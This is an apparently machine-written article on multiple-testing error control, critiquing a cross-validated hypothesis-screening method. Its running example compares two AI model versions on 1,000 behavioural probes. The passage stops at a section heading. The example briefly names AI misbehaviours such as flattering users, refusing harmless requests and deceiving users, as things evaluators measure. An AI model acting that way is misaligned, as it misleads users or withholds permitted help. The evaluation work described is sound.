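# Cross-validated screening of hypotheses and family-wise error control when many behavioural probes of an AI model are tested

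## Error rates when many probes are tested at once

Multiple testing is the statistical problem of running many significance tests on the same data. One test carries a small, known risk of a false alarm, but across hundreds of tests false alarms are almost certain unless the analyst holds each test to a stricter standard, which also causes more real effects to be missed. Geneticists and brain-imaging researchers have faced this trade-off for decades. Evaluators of AI models now face it too, because a language model can score transcripts on any number of behaviours. One solution is to drop the unpromising behaviours first and test only the rest. Cai, Hejazi and Hubbard (2017), in *Data-adaptive statistics for multiple hypothesis testing in high-dimensional settings*, proposed doing this by cross-validation, which uses the same data in turn to choose hypotheses and to test them. To determine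 whether this procedure preserves the usual guarantee against false alarms, we first need to define that guarantee.

### One probe

An evaluator might compare a developer's old and new versions of a model by collecting 50 transcripts from each, all from separate conversations (n = 100 in total). A judge model then marks each transcript yes or no on m = 1,000 probes. Each probe measures one behaviour, such as whether the model flatters the user or refuses a harmless request.

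This is close to current practice. Anthropic has used Petri, its open-source toolbox of alignment tests, in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model simulates the scenarios and another scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after interventions such as knowledge editing, and tests up to 135 hypotheses about behavioural differences on a single set of prompts.

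Each probe has its own null hypothesis, which is that transcripts from the two versions have the same probability of a yes. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of how language models behave under test in Indic languages, includes an equally simple null hypothesis, that a given model in a given language refuses with the same probability under two different cues.

To test a null hypothesis, the evaluator needs a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the null hypothesis is false. The natural one here is the difference between the two versions' counts of yes. Suppose the old version flatters the user in 10 of 50 transcripts and the new one in 22 of 50, a difference of 12. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. If the versions do not differ, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary,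 so the evaluator can calculate the p-value by considering every way of dividing the 100 transcripts (32 of them with a yes) into two piles of 50 and finding the share that produce a difference of 12 or more. Here the p-value is about 0.018. Statisticians call this method Fisher's exact test.

When a null hypothesis is true, the probability that a valid p-value is at or below any number u is at most u. Everything else here depends on this property, which Lehmann and Romano (2005) prove in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*. An evaluator who rejects a null hypothesis whenever p ≤ 0.05 therefore rejects a true one at most 5% of the time.

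### A thousand probes

Suppose the evaluator tests all 1,000 probes at the 0.05 level and the new version behaves exactly like the old one. The expected number of false positives is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, though it is somewhat lower with yes/no marks, because the p-value moves in steps and a behaviour that hardly ever occurs cannot produce a small one. The evaluator could publish a list of about fifty behavioural changes, each "significant at the 5% level", and all of them would be due to chance. Even with 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

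Rosenblatt (2013), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates*, retells a story that the statistician John Tukey used in lectures. A young psychologist administers 250 tests, finds that 11 are significant at the 0.05 level, and is pleased until a senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. In a similar case from language-model research, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports 720 tests for differences between the personas assigned to four models. Five were significant, and two of those remained so after a correction for multiple testing.

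### Which errors to count

The classical remedy is to bound the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis in a family of tests. The evaluator wants it to be at most α, here 0.05. Which tests belong to a family is a matter of judgement. The persona study corrected separately within sex, ethnicity and type of migrant, because its authors did not aim to compare across those groups. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* has separate families for harmful and benign prompts, with 24 tests in each. In the running example the family is all 1,000 probes, since the evaluator would report a change in any of them.

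The FWER depends on which null hypotheses are true, and this is unknown. The simplest case is the global null, in which all of them are true. A procedure has only weak control if it keeps the FWER at or below α in that case alone. It has strong control if it does so whichever null hypotheses are true.

Weak and strong control can differ enormously. An evaluator might first run one overall test, at 0.05, of whether the versions differ in any way, and if it rejects, test every probe at 0.05 without correction. Under the global null this is safe, because the evaluator stops at the first step 95% of the time. But if one behaviour has changed drastically, the overall test correctly rejects almost every time, and the evaluator then gets up to about 50 false positives from the other 999 probes. Two versions of a model usually differ somewhere, so an evaluator who wants to name the behaviours that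 changed needs strong control.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, with the share set to zero when nothing is rejected. Under the global null every rejection is false, so the share is either zero or one and the FDR equals the FWER. When some null hypotheses are false, the FDR is at most as large as the FWER and often much smaller, so procedures that control only the FDR can detect more. If an evaluator rejects 40 null hypotheses, two of them wrongly, the false share is 5%, which is tolerable by the FDR standard even though the study is one of the failures that FWER control should limit to at most one study in twenty.

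The choice depends on how serious a single error would be. Rosenblatt contrasts a set of candidate diagnostics for a disease, where adopting one useless test is unacceptable, with a catalogue of personality differences between the sexes, where a few errors are tolerable if most of the entries are right. An evaluator's situation is like the diagnostic case when a few claims must each hold, for instance when a release decision may depend on the claim that the new version deceives users more often. FDR control gives weak protection there because it bounds an average over the whole list, and the one claim that a reader picks out may be much more likely to be false.

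For a list of leads to follow up, the false discovery rate (FDR) is the more suitable error rate to control. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals for drug development, where too large a fraction of false leads would burden the confirmatory phase. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, argue for the same control when searching for behavioural patterns in generative models. They found that existing methods in which a language model proposes the patterns often had FDRs between 0.4 and 0.95.

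### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest way to control the FWER is the Bonferroni correction: reject a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most α/m. In the example that is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The proof takes one line. Write m₀ for the number of true null hypotheses. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

FWER ≤ Σ P(pᵢ ≤ α/m) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α,

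where the sum runs over the true null hypotheses. Roquain (2010), in *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses*, reaches the same end by showing first that the expected number of false rejections is at most α.

The argument holds for any set of true null hypotheses, so it gives strong control of the family-wise error rate. It also holds under any dependence between the probes. This matters because all 1,000 sets of marks come from the same 100 transcripts, and probes for flattery and unearned agreement will tend to be correlated. The proof uses only the property that Lehmann and Romano established for a single p-value, applied to each true null hypothesis at u = α/m.

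The cost is in power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Go back to the flattery probe, with the old version at 10 yeses out of 50, and ask how many the new version must show before Fisher's exact test passes the corrected threshold:

| Number of tests corrected for | Threshold for each p-value | Yeses needed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 31 |

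The jump from 10 to 22 looked significant on its own, but it is far too small to be significant once the evaluator corrects for 1,000 probes. The rate of flattery would have to triple. *adaptest* (Cai, Hubbard and Hejazi, 2018), which describes the authors' software for the 2017 procedure, cites a more general calculation that a test with 80% power by itself has about 50% when it is one of 10 Bonferroni-adjusted tests and about 10% when it is one of 1,000. The paper's demonstration has the same dimensions as the running example, with 100 observations and 1,000 outcomes, and the simulated treatment affects ten of those outcomes. Refinements such as Holm's recover some of the lost power under the same assumptions, but the smallest p-value must still be below α/m.

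Most of the 1,000 probes may have no chance of showing a difference, but each one still tightens the threshold for the rest. With k = 20 hypotheses, the threshold would be 0.0025, fifty times looser. An evaluator who could identify the 20 promising probes before seeing any transcripts would test only those and correct for 20. Evaluators usually can't, so they are tempted to screen, which means using data to decide which hypotheses to test.

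### Choosing and testing on the same transcripts

Screening and testing probes on the same transcripts can push the error rate far above its target. In the crudest version, the evaluator computes all 1,000 differences, keeps the 20 largest, and tests those 20 on the same transcripts at 0.0025. The 20 largest differences have roughly the 20 smallest p-values, and under the global null, 1,000 probes produce up to 2.5 p-values below 0.0025 on average. If the probes are independent and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%, rather than the 5% the evaluator expects. Yes/no marks would lower this chance somewhat, but it would still be far above 5%.

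The Bonferroni proof fails here because the correction accounts for only the 20 chosen probes, not the other 980 that were searched. A probe gets into the top 20 because its p-value is small, so a chosen probe's p-value no longer has at most a 0.0025 chance of falling below 0.0025 when the null hypothesis is true, as the proof requires. The chance is instead 2.5/20 on average, or one in eight.

Neuroscientists call this double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues used all their data to select the points in a brain image that responded to the experimental conditions, then divided the data into a training half and a test half. Their classifier appeared to identify which task a person was doing from brain activity with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they selected the points on data independent of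 the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to the chance level of 50%. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* reports a similar result from a simulation with 160 samples and 20,000 features of pure noise. Accuracy was 91% after selecting features on the full data, and 45 to 56% after selecting them on the training set alone. In both cases, holding out a test set did not prevent the inflated accuracy, because the selection had already used that set.

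### Holding data out

These experiments suggest setting some transcripts aside before looking at any of them. The evaluator ranks the probes on the remaining transcripts, the screening sample, and tests the top 20 on the ones set aside, the estimation sample. Because the 20 probes are chosen without using the estimation sample, a true null hypothesis among them has a valid p-value again, provided the transcripts are independent of one another. The Bonferroni proof then holds with k in place of m. In Pope and colleagues' version of this method, a language model proposes hypotheses from one part of the prompts, and the significance tests use the other part.

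The drawback is that splitting the transcripts leaves fewer for each step. If the evaluator sets aside ten transcripts, five from each version, the smallest p-value that Fisher's exact test can give is 2/252, about 0.008, so no probe could reach 0.0025. Setting aside more transcripts leaves fewer for finding the right probes.

Cross-validation is the usual method when data are too scarce for a single split. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, recount that it began with the observation in the early 1930s that a method looks better than it is on the data that shaped it. In V-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into V roughly equal parts, called folds. The analyst holds out each fold in turn, fits a predictive model to the others and measures its error on the held-out fold. The average of the V errors estimates how the method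 would do on new data. With V = 10 in the running example, each fold has ten transcripts, and every transcript is in the estimation sample for one round and the screening sample for nine. Cai and colleagues use the same procedure to choose hypotheses instead of fitting a predictive model. They rank the hypotheses on nine tenths of the data, estimate on the last tenth, repeat this for each fold, pool the results and correct only for the hypotheses kept.

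Within each round, the estimation sample is independent of the screening sample that chose the probes, as with a single split. Across rounds, however, each transcript is used for both purposes, helping to choose probes nine times and to test them once. Any two of the ten screening samples share 80 transcripts, but they may not choose the same 20 probes. The question is whether an evaluator who pools the ten folds and corrects for 20 tests still has at most a 5% chance of making at least one false rejection, whichever of the 1,000 null hypotheses are true.

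## The cross-validated screening procedure step by step

Cai and colleagues designed their procedure for biomedical studies that measure thousands of molecules in a small number of people. Their main motive is the loss of power from running so many tests. Their 2018 software paper cites a calculation by Lazzeroni and Ray in which a test with 80% power on its own has 10% power as one of 1,000 tests and 1% as one of 100,000. By the same calculation, it would have about 41% power as one of 20. An evaluator who could correct for 20 probes instead of 1,000, and still test them on all 100 transcripts, would therefore detect about four times as many effects of that size.

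The 2017 paper gives a second reason for screening, the accuracy of the p-values. Many tests rely on a normal approximation, and the approximation tends to be worst in the far tails. A threshold of 0.00005 lies about four standard errors from zero, while 0.0025 lies about three. Cai and colleagues cite Gerlovina and Hubbard, who found that error rates can far exceed their targets when the sample is too small for the number of tests. Testing fewer hypotheses would ease this problem, though an evaluator with yes/no marks can avoid it by using Fisher's exact test.

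### The algorithm

The input is a set of n independent units. Each has a binary exposure, a vector of m outcomes and, optionally, some covariates, which are facts about the unit that the exposure cannot have affected. In the running example a unit is a transcript, the exposure is the model version (1 for new, 0 for old), and the outcomes are the marks on the 1,000 probes. A covariate might be the topic of the scenario. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

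1. Divide the transcripts at random into V = 10 folds of ten.
2. Set one fold aside as the estimation sample. On the other 90 transcripts, the screening sample, subtract each probe's rate of yes under the old version from its rate under the new one, and rank the 1,000 probes by this difference.
3. Keep the k = 20 probes at the top of the ranking.
4. Estimate the difference again for those 20 probes, using only the ten transcripts set aside.
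5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every fold has been the estimation sample once.
6. Pool the estimates over the ten folds, and average each probe's rank over the ten screening samples.
7. Compute a p-value for each pooled estimate.
8. Correct the 20 p-values for 20 tests, ignoring the other 980 probes.

The ranking in step 2 uses the signed difference, so the top 20 will contain only behaviours that became more common. *Package ‘adaptest’* (Cai, Hejazi and Hubbard, 2019), the manual for their R software, also describes options to rank by decrease or by absolute size. The microRNA example in the 2017 paper runs the procedure once in each direction and corrects each run separately. An evaluator who did the same with k = 20 would run 40 tests and should correct for all 40.

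Ranking by raw difference also favours common behaviours over rare ones. Suppose in a screening sample of 45 transcripts per version, one behaviour goes from 17 yeses to 27 and another from 0 to 8. The first ranks higher, but its p-value under Fisher's exact test is about 0.06, against about 0.006 for the second. This is the wrong order for an evaluator looking for rare but serious misbehaviour. The software can instead rank by the p-values of t-tests or by any rule the user writes.

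The procedure does not determine k. Cai and colleagues use 30 in one place, which they call an arbitrary choice, and 15 in another. The evaluator has to fix k in advance, because trying several values and reporting the most favourable one is a further selection that the correction in step 8 does not account for.

The estimates in step 4 are crude. With five transcripts per version in a fold, each difference is a multiple of 0.2, so one fold is too little to distinguish a real change from noise except in extreme cases. The folds may also be unbalanced, because the released code assigns units to them without regard to exposure, so an evaluator should arrange the five-and-five split deliberately. When there are covariates, the procedure replaces the plain difference with targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which predicts the outcome from the exposure and the covariates and then corrects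 the prediction using each unit's probability of exposure.

Step 6 is the least clear part of the paper. Screening on the ten samples may select anywhere from 20 to 200 different probes in total. Cai and colleagues write that they average the estimates for every outcome selected in any fold, yet they correct exactly k p-values, and their results tables list exactly k outcomes in order of average rank. They most likely use the average ranks to cut the list back to k. As written, the formula also averages a probe's estimates over all V folds, including those where screening did not select the probe.

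They also recommend the average rank, and the percentage of folds in which an outcome reached the top k, as measures of robustness. These figures can make a finding look more robust than it is, because the screening samples overlap. Any two samples share 80 of their 90 transcripts, so a probe's differences in the two have a correlation of about 0.89 even if the model versions behave identically. A probe that stands out by chance in the full set of transcripts will usually stand out in most of the screening samples too. Selecting a probe in all ten folds is therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent replications.

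### The p-values

The p-value in step 7 requires a standard error, which the procedure calculates from the influence curve. This function gives each transcript a number for how much the estimate would change if that transcript counted slightly more. If the numbers are large, the estimate depends heavily on which transcripts the evaluator happened to collect, so its standard error is large.

The flattery probe from the previous section shows the arithmetic. The rate of yes is 10/50 = 0.20 for the old version and 22/50 = 0.44 for the new one. Code a yes as 1 and a no as 0. With equal numbers from each version and no covariates, the influence curve is

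- 2 × (mark − 0.44) for a transcript from the new version, which is 1.12 for a yes and −0.88 for a no;
- −2 × (mark − 0.20) for a transcript from the old version, which is −1.60 for a yes and 0.40 for a no.

The 100 numbers average zero, and their squares average 0.813. The standard error is the square root of 0.813/100, or 0.090. The difference of 0.24 is therefore 2.66 standard errors from zero, and the normal distribution gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.008. Fisher's exact test gave 0.018 for the same counts, so the normal approximation is less strict at this sample size.

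With covariates W, exposure A and outcome Y, the general formula is

D = (2A − 1)/g × (Y − Q(A, W)) + Q(1, W) − Q(0, W) − Ψ,

where Q(a, W) is the expected outcome for a unit with exposure a and covariates W, g is the probability of the exposure that the unit actually had, and Ψ is the effect. In the flattery example g is 1/2 and the last three terms cancel.

In the full procedure, the analyst computes these numbers on each held-out fold and stacks them, so that every pooled estimate has a column of n values. *get_pval* (2020), the documentation for this step of the software, describes that input and a normal approximation for the p-value. *adaptest old*, an older version of the source code that Cai, Hubbard and Hejazi keep for reference, fits the rates on the held-out fold itself. Five transcripts lie closer to their own average than to the true rate, so their squared deviations are about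 a fifth too small on average. For a probe that the evaluator named in advance and tested in all ten folds, a p-value threshold of 0.0025 would then correspond to a true error rate of about 0.007. Screening does not cause this flaw, and larger folds would reduce it.

Step 8 corrects for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the FDR under suitable conditions. It sorts the k p-values, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most r × 0.05/k, and rejects the r null hypotheses with the smallest p-values. With k = 20, the flattery probe's p-value of 0.008 would count as significant if at least three of the other 19 p-values were also below 0.01. It would not be significant if an evaluator used the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 to control the FWER instead.

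### What the authors claimed and what they showed

The central promise of the 2017 paper is valid statistical inference without pre-specified hypotheses. Cai and colleagues also expect their statistics to improve on pre-specified ones in power and control of false positives. In the introduction they announce theorems on the method's behaviour in large samples and inference by bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, but the paper contains neither. It gives a separate normal approximation for each outcome's estimate, under unspecified regularity conditions, and refers to earlier work for the derivation. The approximation does not cover the FWER, which is the chance of at least one false rejection, among k outcomes that the analyst chose with the same data, and the paper has no theorem about it.

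The empirical evidence consists of one simulated data set and one study of microRNA in workers exposed to benzene. In both, the procedure produces more significant results than a direct Benjamini–Hochberg correction. That would be a gain in power if the error rate stayed at its target, but neither example can establish that it did. In the benzene study, nobody knows which null hypotheses are true. In the simulation the true nulls are known, but a single data set shows very little about how often the procedure makes a false rejection. Measuring the FWER would require generating many data sets and counting the share with at least one false rejection. A thousand would be enough to estimate a true rate of 5% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The paper mentions repeating the simulation with other noise levels and sample sizes but reports no error rates from those runs.

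The paper's own claim is about the FDR, and it supports that claim with examples. It also suggests that in practice an analyst can choose the significance cutoff by looking at the trend of the sorted p-values, which would weaken any guarantee because the threshold then depends on the results.

The 2018 software paper also contains a single simulated example, for which Cai and colleagues state that they computed the p-values on data separate from the data used for the average ranks. This is true within one fold but can't be true of the pooled results, because the ten screening samples behind each average rank together include all 100 observations, and so do the ten estimation samples.

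### The software and its later history

Cai and colleagues released adaptest in May 2018 through Bioconductor, a large repository of R packages for analysing biological data, where it remained for six releases. In September 2020, Shepherd (2020) announced in *List of Deprecated Packages for Bioc3.12* that the packages deprecated in release 3.12 would be removed from 3.13, explaining that their maintainers had not replied or emails to them had bounced. The accompanying *Final List of Deprecated Packages for Bioc3.12* places adaptest under "unresponsive/not-maintained", and Bioconductor's *Removed Packages* shows that it was gone by release 3.13.

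The package was removed because of a maintenance problem, not because of its statistics. By May 2021 it could not run its own example, according to Bioconductor's *CHECK report for adaptest on malbec1* (2021). The code checks whether its input belongs to a certain class, and the check must return a single result. In R 4.0 and later a matrix belongs to two classes, so the check returned two results and the program stopped.

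The package seems to have had few users. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, records two stars for the repository and no changes after January 2020. *R/adaptest*, the repository's front page by Cai and Hejazi, cites the 2017 paper as an undated manuscript. Nobody else appears to have published a critique of the procedure or a study of its error rate.

The wider idea of a data-adaptive target parameter, a quantity whose definition depends on the screening sample, has had more success. *Semiparametric discovery and estimation of interaction in mixed exposures using stochastic interventions* searches one part of the data for pairs of chemicals that interact and estimates the strongest interactions on another part, optionally rotating the two parts over folds. It warns that using the same data for both steps would make the confidence intervals too narrow. *Discovery of critical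 thresholds in mixed exposures and estimation of policy intervention* applies the same approach to finding harmful ranges of exposure. Both papers estimate an effect selected using the data, and neither provides evidence about screening 1,000 named hypotheses and correcting for 20.

### Three ways to pool the folds

The instruction to pool over the folds can mean at least three things, and the error rate depends on which one the evaluator adopts. Suppose flattery ranks first and unearned agreement second in six of the ten screening samples, and the order is reversed in the other four.

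The text of the 2017 paper describes per-probe pooling. The evaluator averages the estimates from the ten folds separately for flattery and for unearned agreement, and obtains a p-value for each probe.

The released software instead uses per-rank pooling. The code in Bioconductor's check report arranges the estimates in a table with one row per fold and one column per rank, then averages each column. The first column holds six estimates for flattery and four for unearned agreement, and the software computes a single p-value for their average. The manual by Cai and colleagues likewise describes the output of each fold as estimates for "rank 1 to rank K genes", and the tutorial hosted by Bioconductor lists the mixture of outcomes behind each test.

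A third possibility is to analyse each fold separately, without pooling. The 2018 paper by Cai and colleagues describes test statistics computed on "a separately held-out subset of data", which could mean ten separate analyses. The evaluator would then test flattery in each fold, on ten transcripts, along with the other 19 probes chosen for that fold.

| | What one test is about | Number of tests | Transcripts per test |
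|---|---|---|---|
| Per-probe pooling | One named probe | 20 | 100 |
| Per-rank pooling | Whichever probes came r-th in the ten screening samples | 20 | 100 |
| No pooling | One named probe in one fold | 200 | 10 |

Per-probe pooling tests the named behaviour the evaluator asked about, but it uses transcripts that also helped to choose the probe. Per-rank pooling estimates each entry on transcripts that weren't used to choose it, but its null hypothesis concerns a mixture of behaviours. Without pooling, each test concerns a named behaviour and uses fresh transcripts, but the correction must cover all 200 tests. Correcting for only the 20 tests in each fold would allow a 5% chance of a false rejection per fold, and so up to 50% across the ten folds. The Bonferroni threshold for all 200 tests is 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which Fisher's exact test can't reach with only ten transcripts.

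## Pooling the folds for each probe makes the p-values too small

Per-probe pooling tests a probe on the same transcripts the evaluator used to choose it. Each of the probe's ten estimates comes from transcripts that played no part in that round's ranking, but their average is the difference between the two versions in all 100 transcripts.

### Why the pooled estimate is not held out

In the running example each fold has five transcripts from each version. If a probe has Nᵥ yeses from the new version and Oᵥ from the old one in fold v, the estimate from that fold is dᵥ = (Nᵥ − Oᵥ)/5. For flattery, with 22 yeses from the new version and 10 from the old, the average over the ten folds is

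(1/10) × Σ (Nᵥ − Oᵥ)/5 = (22 − 10)/50 = 0.24.

This is the full-sample difference, D, which is the same however the transcripts are split into folds. The pooled standard error also uses all 100 transcripts, so the p-value is almost the same as the evaluator would have got without cross-validation.

The ranking depends on the same number. In the 90 transcripts outside fold v, the difference is

sᵥ = (10D − dᵥ)/9,

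and the average of these ten screening differences is D again. Within one round, sᵥ and dᵥ are independent, as the procedure intends. But sᵥ and D have a correlation of √0.9, or about 0.95. Suppose the versions do not really differ on some probe, and the new one gets 12 more yeses by luck. Each screening sample contains most of that excess, which puts the probe high in the ranking. The ten estimation samples together contain all of it, and the evaluator then counts it as evidence.

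In its usual role, cross-validation avoids this problem because the analyst fits a new predictive model in each round and uses it to predict only the fold left out of the fitting. A probe involves no fitting, so the evaluator measures the same thing in every fold. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes a similar point about prompts for labelling text with a language model. If researchers choose the best of several prompts and report its score on the same labelled data they used to choose it, the score will be too optimistic, even though they haven't trained anything.

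The identity is exact only for plain differences computed on folds with equal numbers of transcripts from each version. Unequal folds weight some transcripts more than others, and adjusting for covariates complicates the arithmetic. With reasonably large folds, though, the pooled estimate should stay close to the full-sample one.

### The resulting error rate

Per-probe pooling therefore amounts to computing 1,000 ordinary p-values, keeping the 20 most promising probes and testing those at 0.05/20 = 0.0025. To find the error rate under the global null, suppose that the probes are independent, that their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that screening ranks probes by the absolute value of z, the difference divided by its standard error. The chance that none of the m full-sample p-values is at or below α/k is

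(1 − α/k)ᵐ ≈ exp(−αm/k).

If nearly all the probes with p-values that small survive the screen, then

FWER ≈ 1 − exp(−αm/k).

| Probes (m) | Kept (k) | Expected false rejections (αm/k) | FWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

In the running example, the evaluator has a 92% chance of reporting at least one change that did not happen, the same as when ranking and testing on the same transcripts without folds.

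The error depends on m/k, so it gets worse as the screen becomes more selective. Adding transcripts or folds does not help, because neither number appears in the formula. To bring the rate back to 5%, the evaluator would have to test the surviving probes at 0.05/1,000, which is the full Bonferroni correction, so the apparent gain in power came entirely from using a looser threshold.

The assumption about surviving the screen is reasonable here. A probe with a full-sample p-value of 0.0025 has an absolute z of about 3.02. In a screening sample of 90 transcripts, its absolute z will be around 2.87, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The cutoff for the top 20 of 1,000 null probes is about 2.33, so this probe is selected in about 95% of rounds, and more extreme probes are selected more often. Averaging a probe's estimates only over the rounds that selected it would therefore help little, because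 the nulls that cause false rejections are in the top 20 in nearly every round.

The other assumptions matter more:

- **Direction of ranking.** Ranking by signed difference, as in the 2017 paper, halves the expected number of false rejections and gives an FWER of about 0.71. An evaluator who also runs the procedure for decreases, and corrects each run for only 20 tests, is back at 0.92.
- **Dependence.** Correlated probes tend to produce false rejections in clusters, which lowers the chance of having any. If the 1,000 probes were really 200 independent behaviours with five identical probes for each, the FWER would be about 0.39. The expected number of false rejections would still be 2.5.
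- **Yes/no marks.** Fisher's exact test would lower the rate somewhat, while the normal approximation with very small folds would raise it.

Controlling the FDR instead does not avoid the problem. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure rejects at least one hypothesis whenever Bonferroni does, and the FDR equals the FWER when every null hypothesis is true. Under the same assumptions as before, applying the procedure to the 20 surviving p-values therefore gives an FDR of at least 0.92, against a target of 0.05.

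### The condition that pooling breaks

Nobody seems to have published a critique of this procedure, but statisticians have studied the general design. Guo and Romano (2017), in *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing*, warn that an analyst cannot in general ignore the screening stage when correcting over the reduced set. They prove that the Bonferroni correction over the surviving hypotheses controls the FWER if, for every true null hypothesis, the test statistic is independent of the statistics used for screening. A single split of the transcripts meets this condition, but per-probe pooling violates it because the test and screening statistics have a correlation of 0.95.

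Van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, measured the effect of breaking the condition. They simulated 1,000 gene-expression data sets in which 80% of the genes were true nulls, removed some of the genes with a filter, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the rest at 5%. When the filter removed genes with small differences between the groups, the actual FDR rose above 5%, and rose further as more genes were removed. Filters based on a gene's overall variance or average signal did not have this effect. The correction assumes that the p-values of nulls are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the difference filter breaks this assumption by discarding mostly nulls with p-values near 1. Cai and colleagues rank by the same kind of difference. If an evaluator keeps the top 20 of 1,000 null probes, almost all of those 20 p-values lie between 0 and 0.02.

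*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) takes the opposing view that a hypothesis can be tested on the data that inspired it, as long as the second result is independent of the first. It treats circularity as an error of theory rather than of statistics. The results are not independent here, but the defence still partly holds for a single probe. If an evaluator cares only about flattery, and flattery has not changed, the chance that the procedure wrongly reports a change is at most about 0.0025, because flattery must both survive the screen and pass the threshold. But the evaluator would report a change in any of the 1,000 probes. Each has its own chance of producing a false report, and the correction allows for only 20.

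### The published simulations

The simulated example in the 2017 paper shows the problem. Cai and colleagues generated a million outcomes, gave the first ten a true effect of 1 and the rest no effect, and kept k = 15 of them. All 15 were significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Seven are real effects (outcomes 1, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10), but the other eight, more than half, are false discoveries.

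The p-values of those eight nulls look like the extremes of a million ordinary tests. If none of a million outcomes has an effect, about half will show an increase by chance, and the r-th smallest two-sided p-value among the increases will be about 2r millionths. The published values are close to this:

| Null outcome | Published p-value, in millionths | Expected for the extremes, in millionths | Folds in which it reached the top 15 |
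|---|---|---|---|
| 16109 | 0.3 | 2 | 70% |
| 910425 | 2.1 | 4 | 30% |
| 975142 | 2.9 | 6 | 40% |
| 491156 | 5.4 | 8 | 50% |
| 398395 | 7.4 | 10 | 20% |
| 963171 | 11.9 | 12 | 40% |
| 619251 | 15.5 | 14 | 50% |
| 23969 | 26.6 | 16 | 50% |

If the p-values had come from data not used in the selection, they would be spread between 0 and 1, with about four of the eight above 0.5. The chance of eight independent null p-values all falling below 27 millionths is less than one in 10³⁵. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, since Cai and colleagues do not discuss the eight nulls. They write that the procedure consistently picks out the true effects among the top candidates.

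Nothing else in the results would warn a reader about the nulls. Their estimated effects range from 0.90 to 0.96, close to the true value of 1 for the real effects. One null, outcome 16109, has a smaller p-value than three of the seven real effects. It also reached the top 15 in more folds than outcome 9, a real effect that reached it in 40% of folds. The estimates for the seven real effects average 1.12, so they are probably somewhat inflated as well. Outcomes whose effects are overestimated by chance are more likely to reach the top 15.

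When the same p-values are corrected for a million tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 millionths. Only outcomes 6, 1 and 4 pass it, and all three are real effects. The screened analysis found four more real effects, but also eight false ones.

The smaller simulation in the 2018 software paper by Cai and colleagues has a similar result. The first ten of its 1,000 outcomes have a true effect of 0.6. The procedure kept 15 outcomes, including all ten real effects and five nulls, and the plotted adjusted p-values for all 15 are far below 0.05. Per-probe pooling would produce such small p-values for particular nulls, but the released code pools by rank, and the paper does not make clear which version produced the plot.

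### The benzene study

Cai and colleagues also applied the procedure to real data on 85 people in Tianjin, China, 56 exposed to benzene at work and 29 not exposed. The researchers had measured 5,639 microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate genes, in each person's blood. Ordinary t-tests on all of them found nothing significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.528. The smallest raw p-value was 0.00045. If benzene had no effect and the tests were independent, the smallest of 5,639 p-values would average about 0.00018, so the full data contain little sign of an effect.

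Cai and colleagues then screened the microRNAs with ten folds and k = 30, once for decreases and once for increases. This time 19 of the 30 decreases and 20 of the 30 increases were significant. They present this as a gain in power that keeps false positives under control.

Two of the microRNAs appear in both sets of results, so it is possible to compare their estimates:

| MicroRNA | Effect, all data | Effect, pooled folds | Raw p-value, all data | Raw p-value, pooled folds |
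|---|---|---|---|---|
| miR-338-5p | 0.83 | 0.8313 | 0.00079 | 0.000155 |
| miR-103a-2-star | 0.66 | 0.6597 | 0.00061 | 0.000199 |

The pooled effects match the full-data effects to the two decimals given for the full data, as the algebra predicts, so cross-validation did not provide a second, independent estimate. Yet the p-values fell by a factor of five for the first microRNA and three for the second, with no new data. Part of the drop comes from replacing the t distribution with the normal distribution, which has thinner tails and so gives smaller p-values. The rest probably comes from standard errors that are too small when each fold has only eight or nine people.

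The rest of the effect came from correcting for only 30 tests. The adjusted p-value of miR-338-5p fell from 0.528 to 0.003. Among the decreases, miR-409-3p was significant with a raw p-value of 0.031, although about 176 of 5,639 true nulls would have a p-value at least that small. None of the 60 p-values would pass a Bonferroni correction for all 5,639 microRNAs.

Some of the 39 results may still be real. Benzene is an established cause of leukaemia, and a study of 85 people could easily miss moderate effects. But the evidence from the screened analysis is weaker than its adjusted p-values imply, and the analysis can't show which of the 39 are real.

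### Strong signals do not protect the nulls

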